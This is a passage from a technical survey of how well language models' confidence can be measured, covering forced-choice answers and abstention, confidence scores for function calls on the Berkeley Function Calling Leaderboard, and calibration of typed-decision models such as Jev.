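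### Rewording the instructions

Most confidence estimates change little when a developer rewords the instructions slightly. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across the versions and averaged it over the questions. On two of the question sets, this average ranged from 1 to 11 points out of 100. It was 1 or 2 points for stated confidence and 5 to 7 for P(True), the probability of "True" when a model judges its own answer.

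This test of steadiness has two weaknesses. Xia and colleagues compared only prompts that led to the same answer, so the test leaves out any rewording that changed the answer. A confidence that never changes would also get a perfect score. To detect this, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the extra difference was only 0.03 on one set and 0.07 on the other. Although steady, stated confidence was badly calibrated on the second set, with a calibration error of 0.61.

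P(True) did better, at 0.18 and 0.25. P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model knows the answer, necessarily had an extra difference of zero because it is computed from the question alone. Yet its calibration error was only 0.06 and 0.08. As in the simulation from the first section, good calibration did not help choose between two answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues used open-ended factual questions, so their results may not apply to a forced choice between listed options.

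### A political test with no neutral answer

A forced choice on a question of opinion can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

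Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Four models, three of them versions of GPT, never picked an answer, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 such replies sampled, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals to answer.

The researchers then applied increasing pressure, from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while both versions of GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Reporting only the forced answers would hide these differences.

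Small changes in wording also changed the forced answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and a Mistral model to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

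Finally, the researchers had the two models write freely, for example in a blog post, and used GPT-4 to sort the results into agreement and disagreement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any.

The lack of a neutral option can't explain these switches, because the writing prompts also required a clear stance for or against. A lean towards "agree" in the multiple-choice version, or towards criticism in the essays, would explain them better. Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-wing and libertarian. But if every switch goes from agreement to disagreement, the political direction of the shift depends on which statements the test phrases in left-wing or authoritarian terms, so the shift may be weak evidence of the models' politics.

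*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses forced-choice political tests because its experiments required millions of responses, and free text would have cost too much to generate. It concedes that the format misses much of what an open answer would contain, but argues that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This reasonably defends claims about a model's broad political direction, and the left-libertarian results above are consistent with it. It doesn't support claims about a model's exact position, or about what the model would write when a user asks for an essay.

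### Ratings with two defensible answers

Rating tasks can also lack an option that a rater needs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that replace human raters, for example to decide whether a comment is toxic. Developers usually test such a judge by comparing its forced answers with people's. For some comments, though, a careful rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

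Suppose 20% of raters think that only "yes" is reasonable for a comment, 30% think that only "no" is, and 50% would accept either. If raters in the last group choose "yes" with probability $f$ when forced, then

$$P(\text{yes})=0.2+0.5f$$

If they prefer to be cautious and $f$ is 0.9, 65% of raters answer "yes". If they give commenters the benefit of the doubt and $f$ is 0.1, only 25% do. The majority answer changes even though nobody has changed their opinion of the comment. The developer also can't work out the raters' opinions from the 65%, because many combinations of opinion and tie-breaking would produce it.

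A judge model might accept exactly the same answers as the human raters and still appear to disagree with them because it breaks ties differently, while a worse judge that happens to break ties as they do appears to agree. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that scored best on the usual comparison performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguous items.

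Their remedy is to let raters, human or machine, select every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" gives the same information, as long as the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise some raters will choose it because they are unsure or don't want to make the effort, and the answers will be ambiguous again. Either solution is easy to include in a schema.

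### Rewarding "I don't know"

When a forced-choice question has one right answer, the missing option is usually "I don't know". In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that encourage a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The full prompt asks for an answer and a stated confidence, lists five principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and gives a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

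If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected payoff of $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. This exceeds the 0.4 payoff for abstaining when $p$ is above 0.7, so a model that took the payoffs literally would abstain below 70%.

Zong and colleagues used PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. After each "I don't know", they forced the model to give its best guess, which shows whether it had abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The table compares their prompt, I-CALM, with three alternatives. The confidence cutoff ranks all the model's answers, including forced guesses, by stated confidence and keeps the top ones, as many as the model answered under I-CALM. Each cell shows the share of questions answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong.

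| Model | Plain question (%) | "I don't know" allowed (%) | Confidence cutoff (%) | I-CALM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97 / 53 | 29 / 22 | 56 / 32 | 56 / 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 / 44 | 70 / 33 | 71 / 33 | 71 / 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 / 68 | 0.2 / 12 | 45 / 57 | 45 / 52 |

I-CALM lowered the error rate among answered questions for all three models, but it didn't add to their knowledge. The reported rates imply that, for every 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It abstained on the other 44, withholding about 35 wrong guesses and 9 right ones. Including the withheld guesses, it made about 55 errors, compared with about 54 when asked the plain question.

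Just allowing "I don't know" had unpredictable effects. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered almost none. The confidence cutoff is the stronger alternative to I-CALM, because it did slightly better for GPT-5 mini and lets the developer choose the number of answers afterwards. I-CALM did better for Llama and marginally better for Gemini.

The models didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a separate test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the error rate to about 29%. Abstaining then scored more than any answer could, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it was capable of. Developers therefore can't set the level of risk at which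 a model abstains by writing it into the prompt, and have to measure what the model does.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

If models abstain because they are unsure, an "I don't know" carries information about the answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They first made GPT-4o choose one of the four, and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option's number, after temperature scaling. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one.

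Confidence in the forced round predicted abstention in the second round much better than the question's difficulty, topic or wording did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, and less often when it was higher. The decline was gradual, though, and confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight, and subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states during new questions lowered the abstention rate to 7%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. By their analysis, about two-thirds of this effect came through probability shifting between the real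 options and the option to abstain.

This shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference between the groups must partly reflect how ready the model is to abstain. Adding that difference would reduce abstention even if the model's confidence in its answers had no effect. The forced round with GPT-4o gives stronger support for the role of confidence, because the model had no option to abstain when the researchers measured its confidence.

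Wording mattered again when the researchers told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably.

### What forcing reveals

The same experiment gives the best argument for forcing an answer. When GPT-4o could not abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. The number of right answers fell by more than half, while accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 5 points, to 69.1%.

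We can estimate which answers GPT-4o withheld by assuming it would have answered the same way in both rounds. This is roughly true, since its preferred option stayed the same for 82% of questions. On this assumption, it abstained on 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. About 60% of the withheld answers would have been correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. Yet the probabilities from its forced answers separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Forcing an answer to every question and discarding those with low probability would probably have worked much better than letting GPT-4o decide when to abstain.

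Forcing an answer also makes models easier to compare, because they are scored on the same questions. When abstaining was allowed, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered fewer than half, so their accuracy on answered questions was measured on different sets.

None of this helps with ambiguous ratings or political opinions, where a forced answer can turn a balanced view into a one-sided one. For factual questions, the two-stage procedure of Zong and colleagues lets the model abstain first and then requires a guess, so it records both the abstention and the guess. A search tool could show the guess as a lead to check, while a program that changes a database could stop at "I don't know". The second call is needed only when the model abstains. Developers should store its answer separately, since GPT-5 mini's guesses after abstaining were right only about one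 time in five.

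## How well can we tell whether a function call is right?

Software may run a function call as soon as the model has written it, before anyone can check it, and a bank transfer or a deleted record can be hard to undo. Developers therefore want to know how likely a call is to be right before they run it. This is harder than measuring the model's confidence in a yes/no answer, because one call contains several judgements, and confidence may be high for most of them but low for one.

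### The judgements in one call

The model has to decide whether to call a function, which one to call and which arguments to give it. Suppose a banking assistant has two functions, `send_money` and `request_money`, which both take a recipient and an amount in euros. Each call in the table fits the schema but is wrong.

| Judgement that fails | User's request | Model's call |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | Did Maria get the 50 euros I sent? | `send_money(recipient="Maria", amount=50)` |
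| Which function | Ask Maria for the 50 euros she owes me. | `send_money(recipient="Maria", amount=50)` |
| Which arguments | Send Maria 50 euros. | `send_money(recipient="Maria", amount=500)` |

The call in the first two rows would have been right if the user had asked to send Maria 50 euros, so nobody can find the mistake by looking at the call alone. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that rejects calls to functions that don't exist and calls with arguments the function doesn't declare. This check is useful, but all three calls in the table would pass it.

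Verma measured how often models' function calls were well-formed and how often they were right on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark whose scorer compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote only well-formed calls even without a schema, but only about 55% of their calls were right, and enforcing the schema changed neither result. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of right ones only from 52% to 57.5%. These accuracies look too low, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of nearly 92% for eight small open models on the same kind of request. Verma's prompts or parser may have caused some good calls to be counted as wrong.

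Developers can also require the model to call a function, so it can't reply in text. Suppose the user asks to send Maria 50 euros but has two contacts with that name. The model gives 60% to a text reply that asks which Maria, 30% to `send_money` and 10% to `request_money`. If a mask rules out the text reply, `send_money` rises to 75%, and the model has to guess which Maria to pay. As with a rescaled "yes", the 75% doesn't show how much probability the model gave to a reply outside the permitted list. An extra function such as `ask_user` would let the model ask which Maria even when it has to make a call.

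### Calling a function when none fits

BFCL includes 240 requests that the available function can't satisfy, such as a request for the area of a triangle when the only function calculates body mass index. The right response is to make no call. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, Qwen3 4B made a call for 37 of these requests (15%), Gemma 3 12B for 78 (33%) and the very small Qwen2.5 0.5B for 215 (90%).

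A model that makes accurate function calls may still make one when no function fits. In Verma's tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were almost equally accurate when a function fit, but when none did, Llama made no call 79% of the time and Mistral only 46%. Qwen3-8B made no call 91.5% of the time, but that figure may be too high, because a scorer can mistake a malformed call for no call. Verma excluded a fourth model for this reason.

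Stronger models make this mistake less often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that top models handled such requests correctly 80.2% of the time on average, while error rates among open models reached 37.5%. The paper suggests that models call irrelevant functions to make up for gaps in their reasoning, but the error rates alone can't show this.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) points to another possible cause, which it calls structural alignment. The details in a request can fill every parameter of an irrelevant function. For example, a function that takes a game title and a region can accept "Spider-Man" and "Canadian" even if the user wants something else. "Did Maria get the 50 euros I sent?" supplies both arguments for `send_money`, though the user is asking about an earlier payment. Earlier benchmarks mostly paired requests with functions whose parameters didn't match,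 as in the triangle example, so they may understate how often models make unwanted calls in practice.

Models also misjudge when a relevant function is worth calling. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and left out necessary ones. Several models used a calculator for nearly every arithmetic problem, including problems they could solve without it and where the call did harm.

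Declining to make a call is only part of a good response. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an agent credit when it tells the user that its functions can't do the job. The agent gets no credit for trying a workaround or claiming to have finished without mentioning what was missing. If two sources contradict each other, the agent has to report the conflict instead of silently picking one.

### Comparing confidence scores for calls

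Ye and colleagues tested whether a confidence score can separate right calls from wrong ones. They used five BFCL tasks:

| Task | Functions offered | Calls needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One | 400 |
| Multiple | Several | One | 200 |
| Parallel | One | Several | 200 |
| Parallel-Multiple | Several | Several | 200 |
| Irrelevance | One, unsuitable | None | 240 |

The eight models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request once, always picking the most probable token, and a parser compared the answer with the expected calls. The researchers left out the 3.4% of answers on the first four tasks that the parser couldn't read, since software couldn't run them either. They kept only the Irrelevance requests for which the model made a call, and every such call counts as wrong.

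Some of the scores need only this one answer. They are the product of its token probabilities, their average and the lowest of them. Other scores need ten more answers, sampled at a temperature of 1. Semantic entropy sorts these into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. The value of $H$ is 0 when every sample means the same thing and 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two groups. The researchers also tested P(True), for which the model saw the ten samples before judging its answer, and used answer length as a baseline. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the eight models.

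| Score | First four tasks combined | With Irrelevance added |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The product did best in both columns, but its lead was small. When Ye and colleagues compared it with an improved version of semantic entropy across the eight models, the product was significantly better only on the two sets of tasks that included Irrelevance. On the other sets, semantic entropy matched or slightly beat the product when they sampled at a temperature of 1.5 or drew 30 samples. Sampling may still be useful for judging calls, but here it had no clear advantage over a score that needs no extra samples. The results also cover only entropy-based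 methods, and other ways of comparing samples might do better.

Sampling is still an option for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. Counting how many of the ten samples agree with the most common answer gave an AUROC of 0.74 on the first four tasks, almost as high as the product's.

### Why more samples added little

Function calls vary less than ordinary text because the schema fixes the names and punctuation, and the values often come from the request. Across the eight models, Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 for calls and 0.71 for answers to open factual questions. Ten sampled calls fell into 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for ten sampled answers to the factual questions.

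In one example, Qwen2.5 7B had to look up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and wrongly added the argument `year=1882`. The samples all had the same meaning as this wrong call and differed only in details such as the style of quotation marks, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The token `year` did have a somewhat lower probability than its neighbours, which the product of the token probabilities takes into account. A check of form would have caught the error, because the function has no `year` parameter.

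How the samples are grouped also affects the results. Ye and colleagues at first grouped two samples together only if their text was identical, so calls that differed only in the order of their arguments counted as disagreement. When they parsed the calls and ignored that order, the AUROC of semantic entropy on the first four tasks rose from 0.72 to 0.74. Using a language model to judge whether two calls meant the same, as researchers do for ordinary text, worked badly. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, it gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping by identical text.

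### How averaging hides the doubtful argument

Suppose a model writes a short call to check a balance and a longer one to send money, with a recipient, an amount, a date and a reference. In both calls, one token is uncertain and every other token has a probability of 0.999. A third call is as long as the transfer, but its only uncertainty is over which style of quotation mark to use. Half the tokens in each call carry meaning, and the rest are brackets, quotation marks and other fixed parts.

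| Call | Tokens | Doubtful token | Average of all tokens | Product of all tokens | Product of meaningful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a balance | 8 | Account, 0.80 | 97.2% | 79% | 80% |
| Send money | 40 | Amount, 0.55 | 98.4% | 53% | 54% |
| Send money | 40 | Quotation mark, 0.55 | 98.4% | 53% | 98% |

The average here is the geometric mean, which is the product of the token probabilities raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. It gives the transfer with the doubtful amount a higher confidence than the balance check, because 39 nearly certain tokens outweigh the one that could cost the user money. A longer reference would raise the average further without making the amount more likely to be right. The product avoids this problem, but a doubtful quotation mark lowers it as much as an equally doubtful amount.

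The results of Ye and colleagues fit this example. The average was the worst calibrated of the four scores they could read as probabilities, and far too confident. It ranked calls about as well as the product on Simple (0.76 against 0.77) and Parallel (0.72 against 0.71). When they mixed the two tasks, the average scored 0.71 and the product 0.75. Calls within one task tend to have similar lengths, so dividing by length changes their order little. Parallel answers are longer because they contain several calls, which probably explains why averaging hurt the ranking more when the tasks were mixed.

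To exclude harmless uncertainty, Ye and colleagues also scored only the tokens where the model has a real choice. These tokens determine whether to make a call, which function and parameters to use, what values to give the parameters, and when to stop adding calls or parameters. Simple rules pick out these tokens from the call's structure, and for one model they kept 54% of the tokens. The first token often determines whether the model makes a call, so its probability reflects only that judgement.

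This improved calibration more than ranking. On the first four tasks, the product's smoothed expected calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091. The product of all token probabilities had been underconfident, and leaving out factors below 1 can only raise it. The average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across the eight models was zero, and no set of tasks showed a significant improvement. The lowest probability among the meaningful tokens was better calibrated than the product, with an error of 0.053, but it ranks calls less well.

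Recalibration could correct the product or the average, but it wouldn't fix P(True). Roughly 75% of the calls were right when P(True) was about 0.2, only 63% when it was about 0.5, and about 90% when it was 0.8. A correction that keeps the scores in order can't make accuracy rise steadily with P(True).

### What withholding calls costs

To measure how many errors a score would prevent, which an AUROC doesn't show, Ye and colleagues withheld the 30% of calls with the lowest product over meaningful tokens. Accuracy among the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96% on Simple and from 79% to 86% on Parallel-Multiple. Adding the Irrelevance requests increased the gain to about 10 points.

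These figures imply that, of every 100 calls on Simple, the developer would withhold about 5 wrong and 25 right ones, and still run about 3 wrong ones. On Parallel-Multiple, the developer would withhold about 11 wrong and 19 right ones, and still run about 10 wrong ones. A person reviewing the withheld calls would find roughly twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size. That review may be worthwhile for calls that make payments, but the score is too weak to guarantee that the remaining calls are safe.

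### The "I Don't Know" filter

Instead of choosing one score, a developer can train a classifier to combine several. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, had a model answer each request two to five times. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then judged from the variation among the answers whether to use the call or replace it with "I don't know". They rated the result with a score that penalises wrong calls:

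$$\mathrm{IDKS}=\frac{C-I}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of right calls, $I$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the total, and an abstention counts as zero. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 calls right, for a score of 0.40. If the filter withholds 20 wrong calls and 10 right ones, 60 right and 10 wrong calls remain, and the score rises to 0.50. Under this formula, a call is worth making whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is too lenient for a bank transfer, but Broecker and colleagues note that developers can adjust the penalty for wrong calls.

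The table shows the scores for Llama 3.2 3B on four of the eight test sets. APIGen is a separate collection of artificial requests.

| Test set | No filter | Text of the answers | Text and token probabilities | Text, probabilities and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
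| APIGen | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 | 0.541 |

On Irrelevance, variation in the text hardly helped, while token probabilities helped a lot. Ye and colleagues also found that sampling was weakest when no function fitted. A model may make the same unwanted call every time, which makes the call look reliable. Broecker and colleagues saw the same problem with arguments. When asked for the average of a list of decimal numbers, a model called a function for whole numbers in all five answers. The filter can also withhold a good call because the model wrote `3x^2` in one answer and `3*x^2` in another. Converting both to a standard form before comparing them would avoid that.

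Two features of the experiment probably make the filter look better than it is. The researchers trained it on reworded versions of the questions in four of the BFCL tasks, including Simple and Parallel-Multiple, and then tested it on the originals. The filter still helped on APIGen and Irrelevance, which are fairer tests. The researchers also counted a group of answers as right only if every answer in it was right. If four out of five answers are right, withholding the group counts as a success for the filter, although a developer who ran one answer at random would have an 80% chance of a right call.

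### Prediction sets for choosing a function

When a model has many functions to choose from, it can also return a short list. Conformal prediction makes the list long enough to contain the right option with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a function as a multiple-choice question and uses the model's scores for the option letters.

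Suppose a developer has 99 requests with known answers. For each request, the developer records the score that the model gave to the right function. The fifth-lowest of these scores is, say, 0.08. For a new request, the model gives 0.62 to `send_money`, 0.25 to `request_money`, 0.10 to `schedule_payment` and 0.03 to `get_balance`. The prediction set contains the three functions that scored at least 0.08. A set with one function suggests that the choice is clear, while a large set is a reason to ask the user.

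Vishwakarma and colleagues ask the model again, listing only the functions in the set. This improves accuracy if the shorter list helps the model enough to outweigh the 5% of cases in which the right function is missing. If the model was right 80% of the time with the full list, then to improve on that it has to be right more than 84.2% of the time when the shorter list contains the right function, because 0.95 × 0.842 is 0.80. They report that asking again improved accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks and on ToolAlpaca, a benchmark for choosing functions. The gains were larger when they trained a separate score to produce smaller sets.

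The method's motivation is that removing wrong options at random from questions with 15 options raised accuracy almost steadily. Pruning by the model's own scores should help less, because it removes the options least likely to mislead the model.

Like the Venn–Abers guarantee, the 95% applies only on average and only if new requests resemble the labelled ones. It also covers only the choice of function, so a set that contains only `send_money` gives no assurance about the amount. The method assumes that exactly one option is right, so a developer has to include "make no call" as an option, both in the labelled requests and in use. Otherwise the set may contain a single function even when none fits.

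### Confidence over many steps

An agent may make dozens of calls to complete one task, and calibrated confidence in each call isn't enough to tell how likely the whole run is to be right. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each right 98% of the time, and states a confidence of 0.98 for each. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, but the share of runs with all 20 calls right depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 67% if errors are independent, 98% if they all fall in the same 2% of runs, and 60% if no run has more than one error.

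Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) made this argument formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the step confidences would give the wrong result. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. A developer should therefore try that baseline before building anything more elaborate.

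Combining early and late steps in one calibration score can also hide errors. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.7 at step 5 in 100 runs, and 80 of them succeed. In another 100 runs it states 0.7 at step 40, and 60 succeed. Across all 200 runs, 70% succeed, so the calibration error is zero, although the agent is underconfident early and overconfident late. Lin and colleagues found such late overconfidence in their data, and they propose measuring calibration separately at fixed points in a run. A score for the finished run also comes too late to stop a harmful call, such as sending money at step 3, so the developer needs a confidence for that call before it runs.

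## Do models built only to return decisions give better probabilities?

A language model's confidence in a "yes" or a function call is a by-product of predicting text. A typed-decision model returns only a choice, a score or a yes/no probability, and writes no text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early access on 15 September 2026. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the company with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. It claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated.

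### Jev's three types of question

A developer sends Jev a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. The table shows each type applied to the valve report from the first section.

| Type | Example | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Does the report support the claim, contradict it or leave it open? | The chosen option, a probability for every option and a confidence |
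| Score | How complete was the inspection, on five levels from "no valves tested" to "all valves tested"? | An average level weighted by probability, a probability for every level and a confidence |
| Noul | Did the inspectors test every valve? | The probability of "yes" |

The confidence that comes with a choice is not the probability that the choice is right. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from Jev's documentation. For $K$ options, the most probable of which has probability $p_{\max}$, it is

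$$\text{confidence}=\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{K-1}$$

The confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. With three options and a top probability of 0.6, the confidence is 0.4. A developer who read 0.4 as a probability would think the answer was more likely wrong than right.

TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. To check the claim that every valve held full pressure, a developer could ask whether the inspectors tested every valve and whether every tested valve held, then have the program accept the claim only if both were true. But Jev answers each question separately, so it doesn't give the probability that both are true. If it returns 0.9 and 0.8, that probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and it is 0.72 only if the two are independent. The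 next section covers Li and colleagues' tests of whether Jev's separate answers agree with one another.

### What the company claims and what outsiders infer

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output tokens, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Independent results support both claims. Deußer and colleagues at the University of Bonn sent Jev 346,009 requests for under $10, and the average response time was 0.36 seconds.

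Much less is known about how Jev works. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models. They note that TypeSafe has named its training method, "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but has not published the design, the training data or the reward. The company says only that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM".

*Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) tries to infer Jev's design from about 10,000 calls, partly by measuring how response times changed with input length. Hume concludes that Jev is probably a language model adapted to process the state once, let each question use it separately, and turn its internal representations directly into probabilities, but calls this speculative. If so, Jev's readout would be close to the first-token probability from the second section, with extra training.

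*Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, a study of police crash reports by Rafe and Das (2026), found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. According to Tang and Zheng, the probabilities in the study's 2.4 million answers ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. This lower limit matters when mistakes are expensive. If letting an unsupported claim through costs 1,000 times as much as a human check, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability that the claim is unsupported exceeds 0.001. Jev never returns a probability below 0.01, so a program that relied on it would send every claim to a human.

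### Building an open version

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how to turn an ordinary open model into a typed-decision model. They built two, called SII-Decision, from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B.

The first step requires no training. The prompt contains the state, the question and the options, labelled (A), (B) and so on, and ends with "The correct answer is (". The software then reads the first-token probability of each valid label and rescales these probabilities. With Qwen3.8-27B, this readout was already within a few points of Jev's accuracy.

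The second step trains this readout to give the answer the model would reach after reasoning:

1. The model reasons about a training question twice, which produces two chains of reasoning.
2. At the end of each chain, the software reads the probabilities of the option labels.
3. The average of the two sets of probabilities becomes the target $\bar q$.
4. The same model sees the question without any reasoning, and training moves its first-token probabilities $p_\theta$ towards the target.

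Leaving out the weights that balance the question types and an extra term for scores, training minimises

$$H(\bar q,p_\theta)+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the readout matches the target. The second term measures how far the readout has moved from the original model's readout $p_0$. It has a small weight $\kappa$, usually 0.05, and helps preserve what the original model learned.

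Suppose one chain ends with a probability of 0.98 for "supported" and the other with 0.22. The target is their average, 0.60, so the model learns to be unsure where its own reasoning leads to different answers. As the second section described, a developer could only estimate this average over chains by repeating the call. SII-Decision is trained to give the average in one step. But Duan and colleagues used no answer key for the roughly 39,000 questions that trained the larger model, so if both chains make the same mistake, the model learns to make it with confidence.

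The training also can't replace reasoning that requires intermediate results. It recovered most of the accuracy that reasoning adds on tasks such as recognising what a user wants, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions.

### Results on JEVal

Duan and colleagues also built JEVal, a benchmark of 11,257 questions in English and Chinese from 36 existing datasets, and tested 25 model configurations on it. The accuracy and calibration error below come from its 10,938 choice and yes/no questions.

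| Model | Source of the probability | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Returned directly | 78.4 | 0.053 |
| SII-Decision-27B | First token | 79.2 | 0.015 |
| Kev-0.8B, a small open imitation of Jev | Returned directly | 49.6 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | Written by the model | 73.8 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | Written by the model | 79.5 | 0.101 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning | Written by the model | 80.4 | 0.078 |
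| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | Written by the model | 80.9 | 0.116 |

Jev was nearly as accurate as the best language models and better calibrated than all of them. It did best when the input contained the evidence. In medicine, finance and law, the best typed-decision model was 3 to 6 points less accurate than the best language model. Kev-0.8B had a lower calibration error than Jev but got half the questions wrong.

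There is reason for caution about the table. Duan and colleagues designed the benchmark, and the model that came out best calibrated on it was their own, a competitor to Jev. More importantly, the language models had to write out their probabilities, whereas the typed-decision models returned theirs directly, so differences in the table may reflect the readout method as well as the model.

### The same comparison with token probabilities

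Deußer and colleagues removed this difference by reading Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. They gave Jev and Qwen identical requests from 37 datasets, with Qwen's reasoning switched off, and rescaled the probabilities of the allowed answers to sum to 1. Rescaling discarded very little, because the median total probability on the allowed answers was already 0.997. The average calibration error over the 33 datasets with choice or yes/no questions was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen.

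The questions differ from those in JEVal, so the readout may not explain the whole drop from Qwen's 0.170. But most of Jev's calibration advantage disappeared when the researchers read both models' probabilities directly. The choice of model still matters, since the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B had an error of 0.184 with the same readout.

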